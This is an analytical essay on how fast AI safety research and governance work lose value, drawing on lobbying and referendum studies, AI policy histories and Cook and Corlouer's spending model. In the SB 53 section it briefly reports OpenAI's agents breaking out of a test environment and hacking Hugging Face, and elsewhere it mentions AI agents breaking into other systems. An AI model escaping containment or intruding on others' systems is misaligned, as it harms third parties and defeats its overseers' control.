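### Old ideas that cheap labour makes more useful

Old work can also gain value, although everything so far assumes it can only lose it. Many ideas in safety research stalled because nobody had time to run the hundreds of experiments needed to make them work, and AI agents have time to run them.

One of Wen and colleagues' best methods, which recovered 93% of the gap, built on contrast-consistent search, a probing technique that other researchers published in 2022. The technique searches inside a model, without using labels, for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. The agents combined it with a way of improving the model by trial and error. In 2026, the older technique was more useful than its inventors could have made it by hand.

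The two experiments had different results on whether people should choose which old ideas to revive. Wen and colleagues found that agents did much better when each started from a different research direction, because agents left to themselves soon crowded into a few approaches such as self-training. Chen and colleagues ran 30 teams of agents from human-written ideas and 30 without, and the human ideas didn't help. But the agents in both groups had read the same literature, so the comparison tests whether a person should pick the starting point. It doesn't show that past ideas are useless to agents, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that it does.

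When old ideas become useful again, the gain should be counted under tractability, not as appreciation (a negative depreciation rate) of the knowledge stock. Appreciation would enlarge the stock, making the field look more crowded and an extra dollar less valuable, but half-developed ideas that AI agents can finish make an extra dollar more valuable. The same probing paper can solve an easy problem and provide raw material for the next one, and only the solved part should count toward the stock used as the divisor.

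## How fast political influence, staff expertise and laws lose their value

A year of AI governance work can leave behind political capital (the access, trust and goodwill that let a person or group influence decisions), officials and policy staff who understand AI better, and a rule in force. These last for very different lengths of time, and people who say that governance work loses its value quickly tend to be thinking of political capital.

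### What lobbyists lose when a senator leaves

The best measurement of how long political capital lasts comes from Washington lobbyists, many of whom used to work for members of Congress. Lobbyists say clients pay for their knowledge of policy and procedure, while critics say clients pay for their connections. Earnings alone can't settle this, because a former aide has both. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separated the two by looking at how a former aide's revenue changed when the senator they had worked for left office. At that point the lobbyist lost a powerful connection but still knew as much about policy.

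When a US senator left office, lobbyists who had worked for that senator immediately lost 24% of their revenue, and they recovered only a little of it over the next two and a half years. *The Power of K Street*, by Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, puts the loss at $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist, which implies earlier revenue of roughly $740,000. The loss was larger if the senator was more senior, and smaller if the departing politician was a member of the House. Former aides also became more likely to give up lobbying.

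Lobbyists' revenue hadn't been falling before their senators left, which is evidence that the later drop doesn't just reflect declining senators hiring weaker aides whose businesses were already shrinking. The drop also appears in a small group of lobbyists whose senators left unexpectedly, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010).

The 24% is a one-off loss when a senator leaves, so it is not directly comparable to the 25% a year that Cook and Corlouer assume for influence. The annual rate depends on how often senators leave. If a senator has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, a connection to that senator loses 10% of its expected value each year, and the lobbyist's expected revenue falls by about 2.4% a year. A connection to a political appointee who stays for two years on average loses about half its expected value each year.

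The other 76% of revenue isn't all payment for knowledge, because a former aide also knows other senators and their staff. The study measures the value of a single contact, and it does so by what clients pay, which may differ from what they get. Draca (2012), in *The revolving door*, concedes there is no direct evidence that clients get the laws they want, although he thinks clients must believe they do. A think tank that gives officials free technical advice on AI may depend less on any one patron than a hired lobbyist does.

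When a senator leaves office, clients tend to move their money from lobbyists who knew that senator to lobbyists who still have a friend in office. The loss is therefore partly a transfer, as it was between drug companies in the statin case. When an AI safety group loses its connection this way, the field loses little if another safety group knows the new senator, but it loses the whole connection if only the AI companies do.

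Some lost influence also comes back. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues cite work by Eggers, who found that lobbyists with Democratic connections took a larger share of total revenue when Democrats controlled Congress and the White House. An estimator who writes off connections to the party out of power at a steady rate will be wrong after the next change of government.

Influence gained through elections may last longer. *Long-Term Consequences of Election Results* (Fowler and Hall 2017) compared seats in Congress and state legislatures that one party had narrowly won with seats it had narrowly lost. The result still affected how the seat's holder voted a decade or more later, and sometimes three decades later. This gives some reason to think that money the pro-safety committees spent on close races in the 2026 midterms will lose its value more slowly than money spent on meetings. But the study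 covered legislators' votes in general, and so far a legislator's party is a poor guide to how they will vote on AI.

### Officials who change jobs

According to the Institute for Government, about 14% of British civil servants left the service or changed department in 2021–22, the highest rate in at least a decade. This excludes people who changed jobs within a department, so officials probably stop working on a particular subject at a higher rate.

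The available figures on departures from the US Congress cover only people who became lobbyists. LegiStorm (2026), a company that tracks congressional staff, counted 866 members and staff who moved from Congress to lobbying in 2025, a record and 60% more than in 2024. Over a longer period, about 1.5% of staff became lobbyists in an average year. Of the senior executive-branch officials who left during the George W. Bush and Obama administrations, only about 6.5% became lobbyists. If the same share of departing congressional staff became lobbyists, total staff turnover would be about 23% a year. Departing congressional staff are probably more likely to become lobbyists than those officials were, in which case the true figure is lower.

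None of the government AI institutes appears to publish a turnover rate. The American institute's record of directors, described below, suggests high turnover in its leadership.

These figures overstate what the field loses, because many people who change jobs keep working on the same subject. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report written by a group led by Scott Singer, lists 18 writers and advisers and records that six have changed employer since working on it. One went to California's Office of Emergency Services, two to Coefficient Giving, one to the Ada Lovelace Institute, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. All six still work at organisations that deal with AI policy. Whether the two who joined AI companies still count towards the governance stock depends on what they do there.

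Expertise also goes out of date when officials stay in their jobs. An official who learned in 2023 what chatbots could do needs to learn about AI agents in 2026. Counting both departures and outdated knowledge, 15% a year is a reasonable guess for how fast officials' expertise loses value. That guess could turn out to be too high, as happened with estimates of forgetting at shipyards and aircraft plants, which fell when better data became available.

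### Laws that narrowly passed

To study how long policies last, the economist Zachary Freitas-Groff traced more than 800 US state policies that voters had decided by referendum since 1900, all with results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A policy that won 50.5% of the vote had nearly the same support as one that won 49.5%, so any large difference in what happened to them afterwards probably comes from the vote itself. Fowler and Hall also used this method, called a regression discontinuity design.

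A hundred years after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Supporters of the failed policies had got them through at a later attempt. Freitas-Groff estimated the half-life of a policy at about 50 years, but it may be longer, since policies that survive their first few decades seldom disappear afterwards. Funders in the effective altruism movement had typically assumed that passing a policy would add about five years to the time it was in place.

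These results imply two annual rates of loss. If 80% of policies survive a century, the average loss is about 0.2% a year, while a half-life of 50 years implies about 1.4%. The second rate is higher because it also allows for policies that would have passed later anyway, so it suits a donor who wants to know what a campaign achieved. The survival rate is more suitable for estimating the effective stock, because a law already in force can no longer be passed, whether or not someone else would eventually have passed it.

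Freitas-Groff's explanation is that people lose interest after the vote, and few care enough to reopen the question, whichever way it went. Policies that had drawn more news coverage or directly affected more people were less persistent. Results for smaller samples of congressional bills and foreign referendums were broadly similar, although failed bills in Congress often passed later in a weaker form.

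Defeat is less final in some policy areas than in others. Advocates who narrowly lose local votes to conserve land tend to try again, and they often win. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) used the same method to study these votes in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*. Places where a referendum narrowly failed later held about 0.5 more referendums, and approved about 0.28 more, than places where one narrowly passed.

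AI rules will probably not last as long as the outcome of the average referendum, because they attract much attention and well-funded opponents and concern a technology that changes every few months. Freitas-Groff thought that technological obsolescence might limit the effect of a lasting policy more than politics would. A rule written for systems that nobody builds any more should no longer count toward the effective stock, even if it is still law, just as an obsolete technical result no longer counts.

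### A revoked order and a renamed institute

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Executive orders usually last longer. Freitas-Groff mentions research in which they were repealed even less often than ordinary policies. But a president can revoke an order without the majority in both chambers needed to repeal a statute, and this one had become a partisan issue during the 2024 campaign.

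Parts of the order survived its revocation. It told federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers, and the Trump administration kept those posts in its April 2025 guidance. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up alongside the order to test new models, also continued, though most of its features have changed.

The US AI Safety Institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in February 2025, amid reports of layoffs (Fortune, 2025). In June that year, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which its parent agency, NIST (2025), described as industry's primary point of contact in the government. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead CAISI, then reversed the decision while he was still being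 onboarded (Mitchell, 2026). The job went to Chris Fall, who resigned in July after three months, according to Axios (2026). NIST's director took over as acting head.

By autumn the US AI testing agency had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the agency's senior officials would move to the White House. In November its staff were informally reporting to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The agency had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

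The institute's technical work and its links with companies have done better than its leadership. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with it in August 2024, and a year later both companies described weaknesses that its staff had helped them find. In October 2026 the data company Scale released DualChem, a benchmark that helps agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. Scale developed it through a partnership with the institute, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

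Work done in 2024 to help the institute design tests keeps most of its value, although outsiders can no longer see all the results. Anyone who spent that year getting to know the institute's director has had to start again at least twice. The opportunity that the 2023 order used up has partly reopened, because on 2 June 2026 Trump signed his own order on advanced AI, which gives tasks to the Treasury Secretary and the head of the National Security Agency, among others. Senator Budd's office raised the new order in a letter that month (2026), along with reports that the institute had been told to stop publishing. Advocates who had worked on Biden's 2023 order could apply their knowledge to the new one, but they had to find new contacts.

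### Later dates for the EU AI Act

The EU published its AI Act in July 2024 and amended it two years later in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which mainly changed the timetable. Rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and education were due in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027. Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

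European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Companies that follow an official standard can presume they comply with the corresponding rule. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards for high-risk systems, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026.

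Almost everything else in the Act survived the amendment. The rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT, have applied since August 2025, and enforcement of most of the Act began a year later. Eight prohibitions, including one on social scoring, have been in force since February 2025. The amendment added a ninth, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, which takes effect in December 2026 according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act overregulates and complains that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", which advocates of the Act could take as good news.

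How much a 16-month delay to the high-risk rules matters depends on when the risks arrive. If the rules would otherwise apply for 20 years, the delay removes about 7% of that time. If only the next four years matter, it removes a third. In both cases the delay hardly changes the effective stock, because nobody needs to persuade the EU to pass an AI law again.

The EU AI Act has also outlasted some of the influence behind it. Two members of the European Parliament, Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, led the negotiations on its text. Benifei won re-election in 2024, the year the Act was published, but Tudorache left Parliament. A group that had put all its effort into Tudorache's office would have lost that contact within months, even though the law remained.

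### California, and whether winning builds influence

One view is that political capital is spent like money. A legislator who has taken a difficult vote for a group owes it nothing more, so each victory leaves the group weaker. The opposing view is that early wins build influence, because a group that gets a law passed gains a reputation and experienced staff, and officials need its help to implement the law. Among the AI cases, California is the best test because advocates there have been through several rounds.

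SB 1047, a California bill, would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to test them for safety, pay for annual outside audits and be able to shut them down. Eight of California's members of Congress opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Newsom then convened a group of AI experts, and State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based a smaller bill, SB 53, on their recommendations (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it in September 2025. Lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill, according to Winshell (2025), *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

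SB 53 requires the developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The law remains in force, but when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the state said the incident fell below the reporting threshold. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill.

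Later wins include frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois, which *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares with California's. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on two new audit laws and to make recommendations on kill switches, auditors based inside companies and wider incident reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). Some of these ideas resemble parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

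This looks like influence growing with use, but other causes could explain much of it. New York's legislature passed its own bill in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, although its governor later brought the text closer to California's. AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems also gave politicians a reason to act that didn't depend on advocates. Wins also provoke opponents, and a US Justice Department task force now targets state AI laws, including California's. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that passing a policy builds support for it, and only slight signs of any reaction in either direction. But he studied public support for particular policies, and a group's standing with officials could still rise after a win.

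California's record is also consistent with advocates solving the easier problems first. Neither of the new audit laws requires an AI company to undergo an audit, and no California law sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release. Companies have fought hardest against the proposals that remain. If advocates now have more influence but face harder tasks, an extra dollar could be worth more or less than before. The growth in influence belongs under tractability, as do old technical ideas becoming easier to finish.

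Newsom's term ends in January 2027, and with it the value of most connections to his office. SB 53 stays.

| Policy, late 2026 | Text | Staff | Methods | Contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order | Revoked | Chief AI officers stayed in post as a role | Model testing continued | Mostly lost in January 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute | Two changes of name, and a mission closer to industry | Two directors gone; others reporting to the White House | Testing continues, but the institute no longer publishes results | Links with companies survived; links with its leaders did not |
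| EU AI Act | Nearly intact, with later dates and one more ban | The EU's AI Office remains | One high-risk standard finished | One of two lead negotiators left |
| California's SB 53 | In force, with similar laws in two other states | At least one policy researcher joined the state | Published frameworks and incident reports | Governor about to leave office |

### One rate for a mixed stock

Non-technical safety work supplied about 500 person-years in 2025 on McAleese's figures. If it had grown by 20% a year, between his long-run average of 30% and the 15% of recent years, the steady-growth formula would give a cumulative stock of 2,500 person-years, close to the total from founding dates. To show roughly how much the mix matters, the table applies a different depreciation rate to each part of this stock. Political capital loses 30% a year, between the senator's 10% and the appointee's 50%.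 Rules lose 2% a year, well above the loss implied by Freitas-Groff's survival rate, to allow for AI laws that go out of date.

| What the work leaves behind | Loss each year | Effective stock if all governance work were of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Political capital | 30% | 1,000 person-years |
| Officials' and staff expertise | 15% | 1,430 |
| Rules in force | 2% | 2,270 |

If 60% of the work goes into political capital, 25% into expertise and 15% into rules, the effective stock is about 1,300 person-years. If the shares for political capital and rules are swapped, it is about 1,870, or 44% more. The governance branch as a whole loses about 19% a year with the first mix and about 7% with the second, so whether it decays quickly depends on how the work is divided.

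Nobody records these shares, and McAleese's tables sort organisations by what they work on, not by what remains of that work. Moses cites an estimate that only 15 full-time equivalents work on AI safety legislation in California. Three years at that level would be 45 person-years, less than 2% of the non-technical total. If other successful laws took similarly few people, rules in force account for a small share of the work, and the first mix is closer to the real one. But the count probably leaves out the researchers whose reports legislators relied on, including the governor's expert group.

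An estimator also has to decide how to classify the effort spent on relationships that helped to pass a law. Many of the contacts made in the meetings that led to SB 53 will soon be worthless, but the law will keep its value for longer. Once a bill passes, that effort should be counted with laws. Work on a bill that fails stays with the resources that lose value faster, although a failed bill can supply material for the next one, as SB 1047 did.

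A single depreciation rate becomes less accurate over time, even if it is right at the start. Suppose all governance spending stopped when the first mix held 1,300 person-years. At a constant 19% a year, about 170 would remain after ten years. Calculating the loss separately for each part leaves about 370, including 280 in laws, because the contacts lose their value early and the laws lose very little.

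## Comparing alignment research and governance work under each measure

In October 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk published Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer's model of how fast funders should spend money on AI safety. The model is the source of the depreciation rates of 3% for research and 25% for influence. It also includes past spending and growth rates for both, so the two branches can be compared by annual flow, cumulative stock and effective stock using the same inputs. Those inputs are four years old and most were guesses even then, but the comparison still shows how much the ranking depends on the choice of measure.

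### Two stocks and their equations

In the model, a single funder controls all the money for AI safety. Each year the funder spends some on research and some on influence, and the rest earns a return. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models that the funder could deploy. Influence is the degree of control over how companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. A funder can gain it through personal connections or by getting laws passed. Spending on influence corresponds roughly to governance work, though it also includes buying a stake in an AI company to affect its decisions.

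With Cook's guesses filled in, the two stocks change each year by

research: x^0.3 − 0.03 × R

influence: y^0.2 × I^0.3 × c − 0.25 × I

R and I are the stocks, and x and y are the year's spending on each. The exponents on spending are below one because each extra dollar buys less as a year's budget grows. Doubling the budget increases the research added that year by 23%, or the influence added by 15%. The term I^0.3 makes influence cheaper for a funder who already has some, since a good reputation helps in gaining more. Cook and Corlouer thought this effect was stronger than the suspicion outsiders might feel toward a group that gathers power. The factor c is the influence that a dollar buys compared with 2015. They estimated it at 0.9 in 2017 and 0.6 in 2022, and expected it to fall to 0.02 as more groups tried to influence AI developers and more companies joined the race.

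In Cook and Corlouer's model, research and influence together determine how prepared the world is when AGI arrives, and the chance of a good outcome rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. Under the best schedules, the funder spends 5% to 35% of its capital each year, split about equally between research and influence. Cook and Corlouer thought funders were spending at most 3%.

The model was soon out of date, because more than half of the $32.3 billion it attributed to the effective altruism movement belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange, FTX, collapsed the next month. An early reader also thought the model contained errors large enough to make its quantitative results unreliable, though the example they gave affects only last-minute spending, which the main results leave out.

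### Where the two decay rates came from

The guesses are Cook's, and Corlouer doesn't necessarily endorse them. Cook warns that he spent as little as five minutes thinking about some parameters.

Cook chose a depreciation rate of 25% a year for influence, which gives a half-life of 2.8 years. He reasoned that the companies funders have influence over may fall behind their rivals, and that each existing relationship counts for less as more companies and people work on AGI. Both reasons concern access to AI companies, not statutes or officials' knowledge, so the 25% is a better guide to political capital than to governance work as a whole. He was 90% confident that the true rate lay between 15% and 300% a year. The upper limit is a continuous rate, at which half of the stock disappears every 12 weeks.

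For research he chose 3% a year, a half-life of about 23 years. Research can become less relevant as AI changes, and people can lose or forget it. Cook and Corlouer guessed that between 1% and 30% of the research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050. Their page converts both ends of that range to a loss of 12% a year, which is a misprint. Losing 12% a year for 38 years leaves 1%, but 30% corresponds to a loss of only 3% a year.

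The 38 years are also a mistake, because 2050 was 28 years away. If 30% survives those 28 years, the annual loss is 4%, and if 1% survives, it is 16%. The chosen 3% is therefore slightly more optimistic than the best case in the thought experiment, although that case concerned only language models, and other research may last longer. Cook's 90% range for research was 1% to 20%.

### One set of inputs, two rankings

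Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave $243.5 million to reduce risks from AI between August 2015 and autumn 2022. Cook and Corlouer sorted its grants very roughly into $132 million for research and $111 million for influence. They assumed that these grants made up two thirds of all spending, which puts total spending at $198 million for research and $167 million for influence. They guessed that research spending had grown by 25% a year since 2005 and influence spending by 40% a year since 2015.

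If spending grows at a steady rate, annual spending equals the cumulative stock times the growth rate, and the effective stock equals annual spending divided by the sum of the growth and depreciation rates.

| Measure | Research | Influence | Research ÷ influence | More neglected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual flow | 0.25 × 198 = $50 million | 0.40 × 167 = $67 million | 0.74 | Research |
| Cumulative stock | $198 million | $167 million | 1.19 | Influence |
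| Effective stock | 50 ÷ (0.25 + 0.03) = $177 million | 67 ÷ (0.40 + 0.25) = $103 million | 1.72 | Influence |

Cook and Corlouer did not make this comparison, which reduces their model to dollars, growth and decay and leaves out the exponents and the factor c.

In 2022, another $1 million would have added 2.0% to annual spending on research and 1.5% to annual spending on influence, so a donor comparing annual spending would have given to research. A donor comparing effective stocks would have given to influence, because the same $1 million would have added 0.97% to its stock and only 0.57% to that of research. The two donors would have disagreed while using the same data, even if both assumed equal tractability.

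The reversal happens because influence spending grew faster than research spending. Total influence spending to date equaled only two and a half years at the current rate, compared with four years for research. Decay widens the gap, because 89% of the research money still counts but only 62% of the influence money does. The shortcut assumes that influence spending had always grown at 40% a year, although it began only in 2015. Starting it from zero in that year raises the effective stock to about $108 million, which changes little.

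### How easily the ranking flips

The annual figures of $50 million and $67 million are calculated from guessed growth rates rather than observed. If influence spending had grown by less than about 30% a year, its annual figure would have been below $50 million, and influence would have looked more neglected by every measure.

The ranking by cumulative total depends on how Cook and Corlouer classified the grants. Reclassifying $10.5 million from research to influence, about 4% of the grant money, would have made the two totals equal. The ranking by effective stock is less sensitive, and would reverse only if about $33 million, or 14%, were reclassified.

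Depreciation rates from within Cook's own ranges can also reverse it:

| Research loses | Influence loses | Research stock | Influence stock | Research ÷ influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (his guess) | 25% (his guess) | $177 million | $103 million | 1.7 |
| 3% | 15% | $177 million | $121 million | 1.5 |
| 20% | 25% | $110 million | $103 million | 1.1 |
| 20% | 15% | $110 million | $121 million | 0.9 |
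| 1% | 300% | $190 million | $20 million | 9.7 |

Research is the more neglected branch in only a small part of the ranges. If influence loses 15% a year, research has to lose more than 16% to be more neglected. If influence loses 21% or more, no rate for research within Cook's range is high enough.

#### Competition for influence

Cook chose a 25% decay rate partly because new AI companies reduce the value of old influence. They also make new influence more expensive. If old and new influence lose value in the same proportion, an extra dollar still enlarges the stock by the same percentage, so this part of the decay doesn't make influence more neglected.

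Correcting for replacement cost lowers the value of technical research that AI agents can now redo cheaply, but it raises the value of the influence stock. Money spent on influence in earlier years bought more than the same amount would have bought in 2022, so replacing what it bought would cost more than was originally spent. Cook's figures for c fall by about 8% a year between 2017 and 2022. Valuing the influence stock at the 2022 price raises it from $103 million to $117 million and lowers the ratio from 1.7 to 1.5.

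Restoring the diminishing returns within each year lowers it again. The proportion that one extra dollar adds to a stock is then roughly

a × (a × g + δ) ÷ annual spending

where a is the exponent on spending, g the growth rate and δ the depreciation rate, less the 8% price effect in the case of influence. An extra $1 million adds 0.064% to research and 0.075% to influence, a ratio of 1.2. Influence still looks more neglected, but most of the gap that the simple version showed has gone.

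#### Research that other people paid for

Cook and Corlouer consider their model's biggest weakness to be that it doesn't explicitly include research that universities and others do without the funder's money. Another $17 million a year of such research would have made the two annual flows equal. AI companies' safety teams may well have cost more than that in 2022. Outsiders also spent money on influencing AI policy, though much of it went to opposing the aims of governance work.

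#### Whether one can replace the other

Comparing two stocks by size alone assumes that a 1% increase in either is worth the same. In the model, whether that holds depends on ρ, which is 1 if research and influence are perfect substitutes and falls as they become harder to substitute for each other. Cook set ρ to 0.3 because he thought of AI safety as mainly a technical problem, but one that nobody could solve in practice without influencing AI developers.

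The value of one more unit of a stock is proportional to 1 ÷ stock^(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0 this is the logarithmic pattern behind neglectedness, and an extra unit of a stock 1.72 times as large is 1.72 times less valuable. That factor falls to 1.46 at ρ = 0.3, and at ρ = 1 an extra unit of either stock is worth the same. At ρ = −1, where a shortage of either stock limits overall progress, the factor rises to 3.0. Cook and Corlouer's runs follow this pattern. With perfect substitutes, nearly all the money goes to research, which they assumed to be cheaper. With very poor substitutes, the funder must spend quickly to build influence.

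### New influence fades too

A small effective stock makes the next dollar valuable on the day someone spends it. But most safety work has to have its effect later, when a legislature votes on a bill or a company decides whether to release a dangerous system. In the meantime, the new dollar's effect decays, as the effect of earlier spending did.

If both stocks stay at their 2022 levels, an extra dollar increases the influence stock by a percentage 1.72 times as large as it would the research stock. The added influence then fades at 25% a year and the added research at 3%, so after t years the advantage is 1.72 × e^(−0.22t), which reaches 1 after about 2.5 years. If the two branches instead keep growing as Cook and Corlouer assumed, the influence stock grows faster than the research stock by 15 percentage points a year. The extra dollar's share of the influence stock then shrinks faster,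 and its advantage lasts only about 1.5 years. Under that growth, a dollar of research is 3.7 times as valuable as a dollar of influence for work whose results are needed in five years. Measured by annual flow, research looked only 1.35 times as neglected as influence.

A general formula follows. Let k be the growth rate plus the depreciation rate. An extra dollar's share of the stock T years from now is

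k × e^(−kT) ÷ annual spending

When T is zero, this is the dollar divided by the effective stock. A high k raises the value when the need is near, because little past work still counts, and lowers it when the need is far off, because the extra dollar's share also shrinks quickly. For a given annual budget, the value is highest when k equals 1/T. A need two years away therefore favours a branch whose growth and depreciation rates add up to 50% a year, and a need ten years away favours one where they add up to 10%.

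#### Short timelines in the full model

In the full model, Cook and Corlouer also found cases in which a funder should spend heavily now even though AGI would probably arrive around 2050. In these cases, research was a poor substitute for influence, and influence either faded quickly or soon became expensive. The likely reason is that most influence bought in the 2020s would be gone by 2050, so early money does the most good in the less likely case that AGI arrives soon.

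In an alternative version of the model, the funder builds up capacity that grows over time, such as skills and trust. The funder can convert this capacity into work that helps at once but loses half its value every 1.4 years, such as calling in favours from policymakers. The best plan used at most about 3% of capacity a year on such work if AGI was likely around 2040 or 2050, and between 5% and 10% if it was likely around 2030. Cook expected money to achieve little in the last months before AGI, when doubling spending would raise research growth by 4% and influence growth by 7%.

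Two months later, Cook's (2022) *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* compared spending schedules for a median AI arrival in 2027 and in 2039. Switching from the schedule for the wrong date to the schedule for the right one improved the modelled chance of success by roughly 20% to 40%, while changing one's confidence in either date by less than 10 percentage points made almost no difference. A funder setting a total budget can therefore work with rough dates, but one choosing between alignment research and governance work sometimes needs more precise dates, because on the 2022 inputs the ranking flips within three years.

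Money also takes time to turn into work. Coefficient Giving cites this delay as a reason for its rapid grant-making in 2026, since organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. If a grant made now pays for meetings in 2028 and the vote is in 2029, the influence has to last one year, not three. The formula should therefore measure the time to the deadline from the date of the work.

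### A gap of 0.7 points

Switching from annual flow to effective stock raises the ratio of research resources to influence resources from 0.74 to 1.72, a factor of 2.3. This shifts the comparison by 0.7 points on the 80,000 Hours neglectedness scale. Research scores 0.3 points higher than influence when measured by flow, but influence scores 0.5 points higher when measured by effective stock.

A shift of 0.7 points hardly matters when comparing causes with very different levels of spending. 80,000 Hours compares about $300 billion a year spent on global health with under $100 million spent on efforts against factory farming, a gap of roughly seven points. But 0.7 points is larger than the difference between the two branches of AI safety under any of the three measures, so the choice of measure determines their ranking.

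### The same exercise with 2025 staff

The most detailed recent count is 604 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs in 2025. Technical staff have grown by 21% a year, and 20% is a reasonable compromise for the growth rate of non-technical staff. The table below shows stocks at the start of 2025. It uses a depreciation rate of 10% for technical work, which US statisticians assume for applied research, and 19% for governance work, the average for a branch that spends 60% of its effort on political capital.

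The last column shows how the ratio changes if the 100 FTEs who test AI models count as governance staff.

| Measure | Technical | Governance | Technical ÷ governance | Ratio with testers in governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual flow | 604 | 500 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Cumulative stock | 2,880 | 2,500 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Effective stock | 1,950 | 1,300 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

With the original classification, governance is more neglected than alignment research by all three measures, and the choice of measure affects only the size of the gap. The two branches now grow at similar rates, unlike in the 2022 inputs, so flow and cumulative stock give nearly the same result.

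Counting the testers as governance staff makes the two measures disagree again, because governance then has more staff but technical work still has the larger effective stock. The three testing groups all date from 2023, so even if each had its present staff from the start, they would have done only 200 person-years of work by the end of 2024. Their 100 people are therefore a large part of this year's effort but a small part of the total so far.

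Other evidence suggests that technical work is more crowded. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000. If that is right and the governance count is complete, the annual ratio is 2.0 instead of 1.2. Dickens, in *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps*, judges technical research considerably better funded than policy, but this is an informed impression, as he says he made no serious attempt to measure either. He doesn't count most of what AI companies spend on policy as a contribution, because they mostly lobby against safety rules.

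Dickens also cites Jason Green-Lowe's estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that there are three times as many governance researchers as governance advocates. If so, advocacy has about 125 of the 500 non-technical FTEs and, by flow, would be nearly five times as neglected as technical research. That gap is much larger than any produced by the choice of measure in the table. The 375 governance researchers would be only about 1.6 times as neglected as technical staff. An estimator who splits governance this way should also split technical research, since a narrow field nearly always looks more neglected than a broad one.

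#### How long a governance advantage lasts

Measured by effective stock, an extra person-year adds 1.5 times as much to governance as to technical work. How long this lasts depends on what the extra year produces, because that work decays at its own rate rather than the branch's average rate. The figures below assume that the branches keep growing at 21% and 20%, and that a person-year of surviving work counts equally whatever form it takes.

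| What the extra governance work leaves behind | Loss each year | When technical work overtakes it |
|---|---|---|
| Political capital | 30% | After less than 2 years |
| The average governance mix | 19% | After about 4 years |
| Officials' and staff expertise | 15% | After about 8 years |
| A rule in force | 2% | Never; the advantage grows by about 10% a year |

Dickens argues that research suits long timelines because a field then has 10 or 20 years to reach a consensus on policy before anyone advocates it. He wants more advocacy because he expects less time than that. The table supports him for meetings and briefings, which are worth less than technical research if the need is more than two years away. But by these figures, a campaign likely to end in a statute is a better long-term investment than technical research, provided that the statute still fits the AI systems of the time. The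 table therefore doesn't support reserving all governance work for short timelines.

### Money in 2026

Spending data for 2026 are much less suited to this comparison, because no large funder publishes a complete split between research and influence, but they do allow a check on the 2022 guesses. At Cook and Corlouer's growth rates, annual spending would have reached about $97 million for research and $183 million for influence by 2025. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team alone granted $157 million that year. Research spending grew much faster than Cook and Corlouer had assumed, and the growth gap that made influence look neglected by the stock measure in 2022 may have closed or reversed.

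Rapid growth also makes depreciation matter less. Coefficient's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding for 2024 to 2026 add up to a stock of about $1.50 billion at the end of 2026 with a 3% depreciation rate, or $1.36 billion with a 25% rate. These differ by only 10% because two thirds of the money is from 2026. At the 25% growth that Cook and Corlouer assumed, the same two rates gave stocks that differed by 79%.

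The flow and stock measures therefore nearly agree in dollars, and the ranking depends on how the money is divided between technical and governance work, which is unknown. The July edition of Manifund's funder table adds up to about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, and the November edition to slightly more. Suppose governance received the same share in both years, and that technical work loses 3% of its value a year and governance work 25%. The two measures then rank the branches differently only if governance received between 50% and 51% of the money. Adding $800 million of older spending raises the upper end of that range to about 55%. Evidence that governance receives a third of the money, or two thirds, would therefore settle the ranking in dollars under both measures.

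#### An argument from flows

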